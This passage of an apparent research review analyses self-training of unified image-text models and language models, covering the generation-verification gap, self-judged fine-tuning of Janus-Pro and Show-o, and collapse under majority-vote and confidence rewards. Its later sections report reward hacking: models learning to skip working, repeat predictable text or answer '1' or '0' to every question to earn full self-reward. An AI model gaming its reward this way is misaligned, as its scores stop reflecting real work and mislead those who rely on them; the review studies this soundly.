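All the formulas describe a single small step, which is a harmless simplification for each step taken alone. In the example with the cat and the noise, an exact calculation gives −0.0224 instead of −0.0216, and Han and colleagues kept their steps small with a peak learning rate of one ten-millionth.

In the July experiments, the researchers trained Janus-Pro-7B on 700 examples for 120 passes, so the model saw about 84,000 examples, counting repeats. Extending the argument from one step to a whole run requires assuming that the pattern of influence stays much the same, so that prompts that resembled each other at the start continue to do so. Ren and Sutherland state this assumption and checked it for handwritten digits and for language models. It is less safe for the model trained on corrupted labels, because that training may seriously damage the weights that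 define the similarities. The researchers also saved that model every 20 passes and reported the checkpoint at which its judge rejected the fewest images, so the published result comes from a selected point in training.

The bound on the neglected terms in the understanding formula also grows with the number of prompts in the comparison, and a real model can receive any prompt.

### The evidence from trained models

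The full kernel is hard to compute for a large model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has 2.5 billion entries for every pair of token positions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the same analysis to language models that refuse harmless requests, uses only the first token of each answer and approximates the kernel to save memory. Han and colleagues replace the kernel with measures of how similar the prompts and images look.

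The revision focuses on cases where the original model accepted a bad picture and the trained model rejects it. These corrections made up about 80% of the gains in understanding for Janus-Pro under SFT. For each one, the researchers used a small language model that turns sentences into vectors to find the most similar prompt in the training data. The average similarity was about 0.8, clearly higher than for randomly chosen cases. This fits the idea that understanding improves most on cases similar to the training examples.

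Their next test is less convincing. To show that the target prompt outweighs its rivals, they compared the similarity between the corrected case and its nearest training example with the average similarity between that example and all the other cases. The first figure was higher, but this is to be expected, because they picked the example for being nearest to the corrected case. The average also includes many prompts about unrelated things, while the proposition gives most weight to rivals that could plausibly have produced the picture, which tend to be similar to the target prompt. For the book and the cup, the important rival is the prompt containing "right", and a measure of sentence similarity may barely distinguish it from the target prompt.

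The researchers also found that the trained model had become less likely to draw the bad pictures it now rejected, as the proposition requires. They reported the same pattern for Show-o, though its judge changed few verdicts. But this drop might apply to all the old pictures, since training on newly chosen pictures lowers the probability of the ones the model drew before. Testing for this requires a comparison with cases in which the judgement did not improve.

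In the July version, the researchers make such a comparison by splitting the changed verdicts into those that became right and those that became wrong, then checking whether the probability of redrawing the old picture changed differently in the two groups. An indirect measure showed clear differences in the expected direction. The change in log-probability also differed in the expected direction, but they describe the differences between groups as only marginal. If shared dynamics were the main reason judgements improve, one would expect a clearer difference in log-probability, since that is the quantity the theory is about.

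They also ran the test in the other direction, using prompts for which generation had improved because Qwen rejected the model's picture before training and accepted its new one afterwards. If understanding had improved too, the model should have become less confident in accepting the old, faulty picture or more confident in rejecting it, depending on its earlier verdict. This happened in 58.82% of cases under DPO and 63.64% under SFT.

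Random changes would give about 50%, so the results are in the predicted direction, but the strength of this evidence depends on the number of cases. The percentages match 10 out of 17 and 7 out of 11, or multiples of these, and a result of 59% would need about 130 cases to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Even if the percentages are reliable, the prediction failed for more than a third of the pictures.

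All of these tests come from runs in which the model was improving. For the model trained on corrupted labels, Han and colleagues report its performance but not how the probabilities of particular pictures and readings changed. The mechanism is therefore a plausible explanation of why both abilities decline together, but they have not tested it in a run where both declined.

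## The case that a model judges well enough to teach itself

Most researchers who have trained unified models on the models' own judgements report that generation improved, and several report that understanding improved too. They attribute this to a model usually judging pictures better than it draws them. If so, it can pick out its above-average pictures and learn from those without outside help.

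### Why judging can be easier than drawing

A model drawing two cats on a red sofa has to get the animals, their number, the colour and the arrangement right in one picture, but it only has to notice one mistake to reject a bad attempt.

The generator does not have to be reliable either, because it gets several attempts. If a model draws a prompt correctly 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts is correct is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%. A perfect judge could therefore find a correct picture for nearly every prompt, even though the generator is usually wrong. Training on those pictures teaches the model to draw correctly on the first attempt what used to take it several.

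Although no model judges its own pictures perfectly, the argument only requires the selected pictures to be better on average than the unselected ones.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the generation-verification gap and measured it in language models. Let $u(x,y)$ be the true quality of output $x$ for prompt $y$, and let $s(x,y)$ be the score that the model's judge gives it. A rule $w$ turns the score into a weight, for example 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Selection then changes the generator's distribution $\pi$ into

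$$\pi_w(x \mid y) = \frac{w(s(x,y))\,\pi(x \mid y)}{\sum_{x'} w(s(x',y))\,\pi(x' \mid y)},$$

and the gap is the resulting gain in average quality:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_w}\,u(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\,u(x,y)\Big].$$

A model that learned to reproduce the selected outputs exactly would improve by the size of the gap in one round.

The formula becomes simpler when every output is either good or bad and the judge either accepts or rejects it. Suppose that a share $p$ of the outputs are good, and that the judge accepts a share $t$ of the good ones and a share $f$ of the bad ones. The gap is then

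$$\text{gap} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f} - p = \frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

If 40% of a model's pictures are good and its judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, two thirds of the accepted pictures are good, about 27 percentage points more than in the full set. If the judge accepts 70% of the bad ones instead, the improvement shrinks to about 6 points.

A model's judgement can produce a negative gap. Song and colleagues measured the relative gap for Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the models judged solutions by answering a multiple-choice question, the gap was 7.46% for the 7B model but −6.09% for the 14B model and −2.30% for the 32B model, so the solutions those two larger models preferred were worse than their average solution. When the models reasoned step by step before giving a yes-or-no verdict, the gaps for the 14B and 32B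 models were 1.79% and 3.07%.

The smallest Qwen-1.5 model, with half a billion weights, had a negative gap with every method of judging, while a Qwen-2 model of the same size had a positive gap with all of them. A model's ability to teach itself therefore depends on how developers train it and ask for its judgement, not just on its size.

### Language models that reward themselves

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early attempt to use such a gap repeatedly. Yuan and colleagues argued that human ability might limit a reward model trained on human preferences, and that a frozen reward model cannot improve. They had Llama 2 70B answer prompts, grade its own answers, and train on the resulting preferences with DPO. After three rounds, the model did better than Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard where another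 language model compares answers. They also reported that the model got better at grading, although the training pairs consisted of answers, not grades.

Later researchers doubted that this would continue. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a successor called Meta-Rewarding Language Models, which starts from the criticism that the original method does too little to improve the judge. If the judge stops improving, so does its feedback, and the model learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses (reward hacking). The successor adds a third role, a meta-judge that grades the judge's evaluations, so that the model is also trained to judge.

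*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a mathematical account of repeated self-rewarding, but with a simpler reward, the log-probability that the model already gives to its answer. Each round of training aims to double the difference in log-probability between two answers. If it succeeds exactly, the new probabilities are the squares of the old ones, rescaled to add up to one, so two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 move to about 0.69 and 0.31. This sharpening helps when the model already favours the better answer. The account lends less support to the idea that checking is easier than producing, because the model never rereads its answer to look for mistakes.

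### Training Janus-Pro and Show-o on their own verdicts

Han and colleagues applied the argument to unified models. Their averages over the six categories of T2I-CompBench++ are as follows.

| Model and training | Generation score | Own images rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B, before training | 35.21 | 26.22% | 50.00% |
| SFT on its own verdicts | 43.29 | 16.98% | 58.39% |
| SFT with the curriculum | 44.18 | 16.92% | 61.13% |
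| DPO on its own verdicts | 35.44 | 25.97% | 55.62% |
| DPO with the curriculum | 35.64 | 25.80% | 56.00% |
| T2I-R1, outside rewards | 42.22 | 18.33% | 55.67% |
| Show-o, before training | 49.66 | 0.95% | 50.00% |
| SFT on its own verdicts | 52.67 | 0.11% | 66.67% |
| SFT with the curriculum | 52.82 | 0.06% | 66.67% |
| HermesFlow, outside rewards | 49.65 | 0.83% | 41.67% |

SFT greatly improved Janus-Pro's generation, and its judge rejected far fewer of the new pictures. DPO hardly changed generation. Understanding got worse in some categories, which can't be seen from the average win rates. These averages count each category equally, however few verdicts changed in it.

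The gains were also uneven. Janus-Pro's score rose by 20 points on colour and 15 on texture, which together make up nearly three quarters of the total improvement. It rose by only 0.05 on non-spatial relations, such as one person talking to another. This fits the argument, because the judge had rejected many of the texture pictures and almost none of the non-spatial ones. A generator has little to learn from a judge that rejects almost nothing. But the judge had rejected about as many shape pictures as texture pictures, and the shape score rose by just five points, so frequent rejections do not guarantee a large gain.

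On general tests of image understanding, Janus-Pro improved on four of five after SFT. Its largest gain was on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, from 32.86 to 35.24. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, it fell from 89.04 to 88.45. The SFT trained the model only to generate images, so even small gains in answering questions are some evidence for co-improvement.

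Training a model on its own judgements also seems to compare well with using outside rewards. HermesFlow trains Show-o using a separate language model to help with understanding and question-answering models to help with generation. In Han and colleagues' measurements, this did not change Show-o's generation score, while training on its own judgements raised the score by three points. However, HermesFlow and T2I-R1 did not use the same training data or settings, and Han and colleagues ran T2I-R1 without its usual step of expanding the prompt. The results therefore show that a model's own judgement can be good enough to compete with these systems, but not that it is a better source of rewards.

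### Returning to the discarded prompts

If a model gets better at drawing and judging during training, it may be able to use prompts that were too hard for it at the start. For this reason, the curriculum in the table extends training and returns to the discarded prompts at the tenth pass.

To find out where the new examples came from, Han and colleagues tested combinations of the original and improved generator and judge. Improving only the judge made 649 discarded prompts usable, improving only the generator made 603 usable, and improving both made 1,091 usable. Adding those 1,091 to the original set of 2,265 enlarged it by almost half, though another table in the same paper gives the original size as 1,326.

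The researchers take this as evidence that both abilities improved. The 603 prompts are good evidence that the generator improved, because the original judge approved the new pictures. The 649 are more ambiguous. The new judge may have corrected earlier mistakes, or it may have become more likely to approve any picture, and the researchers report no outside check of these pictures. The extra examples raised the generation score by only 0.89 points, compared with 8.08 for ordinary SFT. Starting the curriculum at the fourth pass worked slightly worse than starting it at the tenth.

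### Scoring each direction by the other

Other systems keep the idea of self-judgement but replace the yes/no verdict. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multimodal Understanding and Generation with Dual Self-rewards*, describe a method that later work calls SUDER. It treats drawing and describing as inverse tasks and scores each by the other. As in *Read It Back*, a picture earns a high reward if the model could recover the prompt from it. A description earns a high reward if the model would be likely to draw the original picture from it. With $|x|$ for the number of tokens in the image, the reward for a description is

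$$R_{\text{describe}} = \frac{1}{|x|}\log \pi_\theta(x \mid y).$$

The model produces eight outputs for each input and learns to prefer the one with the highest reward over the one with the lowest.

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-7B on 5,600 prompts and a set of images without ever showing it a prompt with its correct image. Its average image-generation score on T2I-CompBench rose by 11.68 points. Its understanding scores rose on three of six benchmarks, including a 7.5-point gain on LLaVA-Bench, which tests open-ended answers about images. They stayed the same on two and fell by 0.2 points on POPE.

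They also trained each ability separately:

| Training | Colour | Texture | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.26 | 48.48 | 74.0 |
| Describing only | 53.13 | 41.38 | 81.4 |
| Drawing only | 78.24 | 72.72 | 77.3 |
| Both | 77.73 | 72.92 | 81.5 |

Training only on drawing improved both abilities, as Han and colleagues found. Training only on describing improved understanding but made drawing worse. Hong and colleagues call the loss slight, although the colour score fell by 11 points. Self-judged training can therefore improve the ability it targets while damaging one it leaves out.

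Two separate models, one for drawing and one for describing, each learned from the other's rewards and did better at both tasks than a single shared model. Hong and colleagues think this is because each specialist gave better feedback, which suggests that the shared model was still limited by how well it judged. Learning from only the best and worst outputs also worked slightly better than GRPO, which uses all eight. They attribute this to noise in the rewards, since a noisy judge is most likely to rank the extremes correctly.

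*Learning to Generate via Understanding* describes a method called GvU, which uses GRPO with only the drawing reward. The researchers used 50,000 text prompts to train X-Omni, a model that generates a picture as tokens and renders it with a separate diffusion component. Its GenEval score rose from 68% to 81%. The largest gain was in attaching the right colour to the right object, where the score rose from 26% to 58%. The generation scores rose steadily during training, and the researchers also report better fine-grained understanding.

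### A proposer, a solver and a judge in one model

*UniCorn* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also let the model write its own prompts. The model was BAGEL, a unified model with largely separate pathways for drawing and understanding. It wrote 5,000 prompts in ten categories, drew eight pictures for each prompt, and scored each picture from 0 to 10. When scoring, it had guidelines for each category and had to explain its reasoning before giving a score. This is closer to the kind of judging that gave Song and colleagues' larger models a positive gap.

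The model then trained on its best pictures and on three other kinds of example built from the same material. Caption examples required it to recover the prompt from the best picture, judgement examples to reproduce the judge's evaluation, and reflection examples to turn a poor picture into the better one for the same prompt. Generation improved on all six benchmarks, and the overall scores on five of them rose by 2.8 to 6.5 points. Understanding barely changed, rising slightly on two tests, falling slightly on three and staying level on one. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they found no significant gains there.

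The most striking result came from a variant without the three extra kinds of example:

| Training | TIIF (drawing, short prompts) | MME perception | MMBench | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 1685 | 84.6 | 52.8 |
| Full method | 74.7 | 1660 | 84.1 | 53.8 |
| Best pictures only | 72.3 | 311 | 24.3 | 23.0 |

When BAGEL trained only on the pictures it had chosen, it drew slightly better but lost most of its measured ability to answer questions about images. Its scores on MMBench and MMMU fell to about what guessing would give on four-option questions. Generation improved, so this is not co-degradation, but it contradicts any general claim that training a model to draw its own best pictures leaves its understanding intact.

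Poor judgement is probably not the main cause. The same judge chose the pictures in the full method, where understanding survived. The variant trained the model only to generate pictures, so it may have forgotten how to answer questions. The learning rate was also a hundred times the one Han and colleagues used for Janus-Pro, which kept its understanding after training only on its own pictures. Fang and colleagues describe a collapse caused by training on generation alone, but did not test whether a lower learning rate or pictures from another source would have prevented it.

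A stronger judge made little difference for a model as capable as BAGEL. When they had Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger vision-language model, produce the training data instead of BAGEL, the average TIIF score was 74.4 instead of 73.8. The score was a point lower on WISE, which tests world knowledge in drawing, and 2.3 points higher on OneIG, a broader drawing benchmark. On their own benchmark, UniCycle, which tests whether a model can answer questions about a prompt from the picture it drew, the self-taught model scored 46.5 and the one trained on Qwen's data scored 40.0.

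### Judging by questions and answers

*Ask, Solve, Generate* starts from real images instead of prompts. Its solver answers each question about an image under several wordings of the instructions and earns a reward for agreeing with its most common answer. Because answers often agree even when the model is unsure, the researchers also measure the entropy of the first five tokens of an answer and use the highest value to identify difficult questions.

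To score the generator, the solver first describes a real image, and the generator draws a new image from that description. The solver then answers the same questions about both images. If it counts three boats in the original and two in the new image, the new image loses credit. Comparing the original description with a description of the new image also checks the scene as a whole.

The researchers applied this to three models that generate images in different ways. GenEval scores rose by three points on each, and understanding rose by 1.9 to 3.6 points on the six benchmarks that report percentages. These are the most consistent joint gains among these systems, but the setup also has the most safeguards. The original weights stay frozen, and there is always a real image for comparison. For some models, the setup also uses a fixed similarity score from a CLIP-style model, an outside network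 trained to match images with text. The researchers note that the solver's quality limits the method and that updating all the weights was less stable.

| Method | Model | How it scores a picture | GenEval, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judged SFT | Janus-Pro-7B | Yes/no verdict, then confidence | 79.4, 79.9 |
| SUDER | Janus-Pro-7B | Probability of the prompt | 79, 84 |
| GvU | X-Omni | Probability of the prompt | 68, 81 |
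| UniCorn | BAGEL | Score from 0 to 10 | 78, 82 |
| Ask, Solve, Generate | BAGEL | Answers to questions, descriptions | 82, 85 |

All five methods raised the score, but the figures are not precise enough to rank them. BAGEL's starting score is 78 in one paper and 82 in another, a difference as large as the gains.

### Correct rejections and false acceptances

Han and colleagues justify self-judgement by showing that models understand better than they generate. They took the pictures that each model rejected when judging its own output and measured the share that Qwen2.5-VL-72B also rejected, which they call weak generation. The share was above 50% for most combinations of six models and nine tasks, and sometimes reached 100%. They conclude that when a model rejects its own picture, the error is usually in the picture.

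This is a reasonable conclusion about rejected pictures, but SFT does not train on those. It trains on pictures that the judge accepted, so the important quantity is the false-acceptance rate, $f$ in the formula for the gap. A judge can be right about most of what it rejects and still let most bad pictures through. In the earlier example, 40% of the pictures are good and the judge accepts 90% of those. As $f$ rises, the results are:

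| Bad pictures that the judge accepts | Rejections that are right | Accepted pictures that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 91% | 33% |
| 70% | 82% | 54% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% |

In the last row, 60% of the rejections are right, but the accepted pictures are no better than the generator's average. Since 60% of all the pictures are bad, a judge that rejected pictures at random would be right just as often.

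Han and colleagues do not report a false-acceptance rate, but their GenEval results give a lower limit. On prompts about counting, 38.5% of Janus-Pro's pictures were wrong by the benchmark's measure, and its judge rejected 2.5% of all its pictures. Even if every rejected picture was wrong, the judge accepted at least 94% of the wrong ones (36 of every 38.5). The same calculation gives these limits for other categories.

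| Model and category | Right before training | Rejected by the judge | Wrong pictures accepted, at least | Right after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B, counting | 61.50% | 2.50% | 94% | 65.00% |
| Janus-Pro-7B, position | 75.00% | 5.00% | 80% | 78.00% |
| Janus-Pro-7B, two objects | 85.86% | 4.04% | 71% | 87.88% |
| Janus-Pro-7B, colour attributes | 71.00% | 20.00% | 31% | 65.00% |
| Show-o, position | 28.00% | 2.00% | 97% | 37.00% |
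| Show-o, colour attributes | 53.00% | 0.00% | 100% | 62.00% |
| Show-o, counting | 76.25% | 2.50% | 89% | 61.25% |

These limits are approximate, because GenEval's automatic detector makes mistakes and each category has only about 100 prompts. But they are high enough for the objection to matter in practice, since both judges seem to have approved most of the bad pictures they saw on several kinds of prompt.

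Yet generation improved in five of these seven categories after SFT. It fell by 15 points for Show-o on counting, where the judge was poor, and by six for Janus-Pro on colour attributes, where the limit is lowest. The training prompts came from a different benchmark, so an exact match would not be expected. Still, there is no sign here that the most lenient judgements did the most harm.

Han and colleagues do not discuss the objection, but their procedure suggests a reply. For each prompt, SFT uses only the accepted picture about which the judge was most confident. A judge that accepts almost every picture may still be more confident about the better ones, and in that case the false-acceptance rate overstates the problem. SUDER and GvU depend entirely on such differences in degree, because they have no threshold for accepting a picture.

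The most lenient judgements may also have had little influence on the training set. Show-o's judge accepted about 99% of its pictures, so nearly all of the roughly 6,000 prompts should have had at least one accepted picture, but Show-o trained on only 226 examples. This would make sense if the researchers used only prompts with both accepted and rejected pictures, as they did in July.

The best available answer comes from the run with Qwen as the judge instead of Janus-Pro. If false acceptances had badly damaged Janus-Pro's training set, a much stronger judge should have produced a much better set, but Janus-Pro's own choices gave about 84% of the gain in generation that Qwen's did. Janus-Pro's choices were therefore good enough for a 7B model to learn from. The result doesn't show that most of them were correct, because Qwen makes mistakes too and chose from pictures by the same generator.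 Han and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with Show-o, whose judge is far more lenient, or with Janus-Pro-1B.

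## The case that internal signals amplify a model's errors

When a model computes a reward from its own preferences, its mistakes carry over into the reward, so the reward can't correct them as a human labeller could. Critics of self-training conclude that it strengthens whatever a model already prefers, right or wrong. On this view, Janus-Pro gained from choosing its own pictures because its preferences happened to be good enough, and the same process would have harmed a model with worse preferences.

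Most of the evidence comes from language models trained on math problems, where researchers can compare the model's reward with the true answers at every step.

### What sharpening can add

The critics' argument starts from the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. A model's samples, votes and confidence scores all come from its weights, so combining them cannot supply a fact that the weights do not contain. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, then explain why self-training can work anyway.

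Their answer is that a model may contain knowledge that is hard to get out. In the worst case, finding a language model's most probable answer to a prompt is computationally intractable, but computing the probability of any given answer is easy. Training on the best of many samples can therefore bring such knowledge out. They use "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model towards the outputs to which it gives a higher reward. A fully sharpened model responds to prompt $y$ with

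$$\hat{x}(y) = \arg\max_{x}\; r_{\text{self}}(x, y),$$

where $r_{\text{self}}$ is a reward that depends only on the model.

This definition doesn't include correctness, so sharpening improves a model only if its high-scoring outputs tend to be its better ones, which has to be tested. Huang, Block and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-Mini, a small language model, gave noticeably higher probability to its correct solutions than to its incorrect ones on MATH, a set of competition problems. Across seven models and six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 samples often beat the standard method of taking the most probable token at each step. The researchers also proved that fine-tuning on selected samples works only if the original model already gives good answers enough probability, since a model cannot select an answer it never produces.

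Critics and defenders of self-training can both accept all of this. They disagree about how often a model's preferences match the truth, and whether they still match after training. In the theory of Huang, Block et al., the original model supplies the scores and its weights stay fixed. He et al. analyse reinforcement learning with a majority vote, where every update also changes the next vote.

### One round of majority-vote training

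Reinforcement learning often maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, with $\beta$ setting the size of the penalty. For a fixed reward $r$, this objective has a known solution: multiply each output's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. With a majority-vote reward, which is either 1 or 0, training therefore multiplies the probability of the majority's solutions by $e^{1/\beta}$ before rescaling and leaves the rest alone. If the majority answer has total probability $p_k$ in round $k$, the target for the next round is

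$$p_{k+1} = \frac{p_k\, e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_k}.$$

The formula is simpler in odds:

$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}.$$

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. If $\beta = 1$, each round multiplies the odds of the more common answer by $e$, about 2.72. The odds of the wrong answer then rise from 1.5 to 4.1, 11.1 and 30.1 over three rounds.

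| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% |

The model used to answer this question correctly 40% of the time, and now does so about 3% of the time. If the right answer had started at 60%, the same calculation would have raised it to 97%.

The effect on a whole set of questions depends on how often the majority answer is right. Suppose every question has two candidate answers, and the model gives the more common one 60% of the time. If that answer is correct on 70% of the questions, the model's accuracy starts at 54% and rises to 70% as it becomes certain of its majority answers. Accuracy on the other 30% of the questions falls from 40% to zero, even though the average rises. If the majority answer were right on fewer than half of the questions, overall accuracy would also fall.

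### When the model converges on its first majority

A real training step moves the model only part of the way to the target. He et al. prove that repeated steps still bring the majority answer's probability to 1, and that the total probability of the other answers eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. That factor would be $e^{-1/\beta}$ if every round reached its target. The model ends up giving only the answer that won the first vote, while the solutions that lead to that answer keep their original proportions.

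The proof requires that the same answer win every vote and that its probability rise by enough at each step. The main text requires only that the probability rise at every step, which is too weak because the increases could keep shrinking and the probability could level off below 1. The full proof instead assumes that each step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the target.

To check these conditions, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four MATH problems and drew 1,024 samples at every step. The most common answers began with probabilities of 7% to 15%. After 50 steps, their probabilities had reached 98.5% or more, and each had remained the most common answer throughout. Training can therefore lead a model to give an answer almost every time, even if it originally gave that answer about one time in ten.

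The first condition is less likely to hold with fewer samples. The main experiments used eight samples per question. In the example above, the right answer would win about 29% of first votes with eight samples and random tie-breaking, but only about 13% with 32. Noise in the vote gives a less popular right answer some chance of getting ahead early, and training would then strengthen it instead of the wrong answer.

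The result also depends on which model is the reference. The derivation uses the model from the start of each round, so the majority's odds grow by $e^{1/\beta}$ every round. Developers often penalise distance from the original model instead. If the majority stays the same, the odds can then grow by that factor only once, and the wrong answer in the example would stop at 80%. But a weak penalty hardly matters. When He and colleagues added one with $\beta = 0.005$, it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. By the formula, that penalty still lets the odds grow by a factor of $e^{200}$.

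*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains an earlier form of the result for majority voting, which He and colleagues extend to confidence rewards. If more probable outputs always earn a higher reward, each update increases the difference in probability that produced the difference in reward. They only sketch the proof of this extension, and it does not cover self-certainty, a reward for making the next-token probabilities as uneven as possible. Their claim that all internal rewards work by sharpening therefore rests partly on experiments.

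### Performance rises, then falls

In the main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on three sets of competition problems, averaging accuracy over 32 attempts at each problem. At first, training with majority votes matched or beat training with the true answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while test accuracy fell.

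The researchers tried to rule out poor settings as the cause of the decline. For five different rewards, they varied the sampling temperature, the number of samples per question, the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the mini-batch size, which determines how many updates the model makes on the same batch of samples. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

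Majority-vote training collapsed sooner when it used more samples per question. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, but lasted the whole first pass with eight or fewer. One would expect this if the reward amplifies the model's preferences, because more samples make the vote a more accurate measure of those preferences but not of what is true.

A vote that picks the wrong answer can still give many samples the correct reward, which helps explain the early gains. Suppose that three of eight samples give the same wrong answer, two give the right answer and three each give a different wrong answer. The vote wrongly rewards the first three and wrongly gives nothing to the two right answers, but it correctly gives nothing to the last three. So while a model's answers are scattered, the vote still discourages many wrong ones. As training concentrates the answers,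 fewer samples get these correct zeros, and once all eight give the same wrong answer, every reward is wrong.

At this point the model has no way back, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every reward is the same.

He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 MATH problems one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. They checked the model's answer when it always picks the most probable token. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident, without changing whether this answer was right. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

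Larger models were not more stable. Qwen3-4B-Base became unstable much sooner than the 1.7B version, and an 8B model from another family collapsed about 40 steps before its 3B counterpart. He and colleagues suggest that larger models fit noisy rewards faster. Han and colleagues, who found co-degradation in the smaller of their two models, believed that poor supervision harms larger models less. Two pairs of language models are too few to overturn that belief, but they don't support the idea that size alone protects a model. Earlier training made a bigger difference. A 1.5B Qwen model that had already learned from another model's worked solutions kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout, while a base model of the same size had almost none correct by step 200. Because of such differences, He and colleagues proposed using the time until collapse to measure how suitable a model is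 for reinforcement learning.

### How voting and confidence rewards fail

A model can raise each reward without improving its answers, and it tends to learn the easiest way to do so. The five rewards produced the following results.

| Reward | A way to raise it without better answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Give the same answer every time | Slow decline, with no collapse in the first pass |
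| Self-certainty | Make next-token probabilities more uneven | Slow decline, with no collapse in the first pass |
| Probability of the whole answer | Write less | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability of the tokens | Repeat predictable text | Repetition |
| Low average entropy | Repeat predictable text | Repetition |

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.99, an answer of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.37 and one of ten tokens has a probability of 0.90. A model scored on this probability can therefore improve its score by leaving out its working, which it often needs to solve hard problems.

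Averaging over tokens removes this incentive but creates one to add predictable text. Suppose a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5. If the model adds 300 tokens of repeated text with almost no entropy, the average drops to about 0.125 and the reward improves, even though the solution is the same.

A majority vote counts only the final answer, so short or repetitive text gets no extra reward. This may be why performance declined more slowly with voting, but the answers can still get worse.

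The word "amplify" is only partly accurate here, because a model that starts to repeat itself or skip its working may not have been inclined to do so before training. It has learned to exploit the reward formula, which is reward hacking. Amplified errors and reward hacking both occur because the reward doesn't measure correctness, but the mathematics of converging on the first majority answer applies only to amplified errors.

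### Learning to agree on one answer

Long runs with majority voting show this most clearly. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems by majority vote over 32 samples per question, and tested it on three others. The model's peak accuracy was roughly double its original accuracy, whichever set it trained on. On the MATH problems and on past questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, it essentially matched a model trained on the true answers.

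On DAPO, the hardest of the three, accuracy instead peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the final accuracy of a control model trained on the true answers. Accuracy then collapsed just as the model's self-assigned reward jumped, while the control model kept improving slowly. By step 1,200, the self-trained model answered every question with "1", surrounded by incoherent text. Self-training on MATH for more than two passes also ended in collapse. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, stayed stable on MATH, gave mixed results on AIME and collapsed on DAPO.

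Other researchers have seen the same decline. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp falls under majority voting for three Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, trained on MATH. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 training steps on science questions. In a question about preparing a sugar solution, the model correctly works out that it needs 68.4 grams of sucrose. In another, about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derives the right formula. Both times it then gives 0 as its final answer. All the samples agreed on 0, so each earned the full reward.

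Shafayat and colleagues explain this by noting that the vote rewards agreement whether or not the answer is correct. A model can earn a reward of 1 by always solving the problem or by always answering "1", and training leads to whichever is easier to learn. On easy problems, the samples often agree on the right answer already, so the model needs only slightly better reasoning to reach full agreement. On hard problems, the answers are scattered, and a fixed answer is easier to learn than the mathematics. The researchers therefore expected harder data to cause earlier collapse, as it did with DAPO.

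In the wheel example, the model could still derive the formula, but it had learned not to use it in its answer. A fall in measured accuracy may therefore exaggerate how much ability a model has lost.

Convergence on the first majority answer cannot explain these cases. Under that explanation, the model would settle on whichever answer it gave most often to each question at the start. That answer is unlikely to have been 0 for the wheel question, let alone for every question, so something must make the questions influence one another.

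### Why many questions can collapse together

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this influence to the model using the same weights to answer every question. Ren and Sutherland's kernel measures how much a training step on one prompt changes the output for another, and Ding applies the same idea to thousands of questions at once. Some weight changes, such as one that makes the model generally prefer answering "1", shift every answer in the same direction.

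In the simplest version, there are $N$ questions with two possible answers, + and −. The probability of + on question $i$ is $p_i = \sigma(z_i)$, and the logit $z_i$ has two parts:

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only question $i$, while $v$ affects them all, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the shared effect. With three samples per question, majority-vote training pushes a single logit by an average amount

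$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1), \qquad p = \sigma(z).$$

This is positive when the model prefers + and negative when it prefers −. For many questions together, the average change is

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}F(z_j),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The first term sharpens each question towards its own majority answer. It gets weaker as $N$ grows, because each question accounts for a smaller part of the training. The second term comes from the shared parameter, which collects the push from every question, so more questions do not weaken it.

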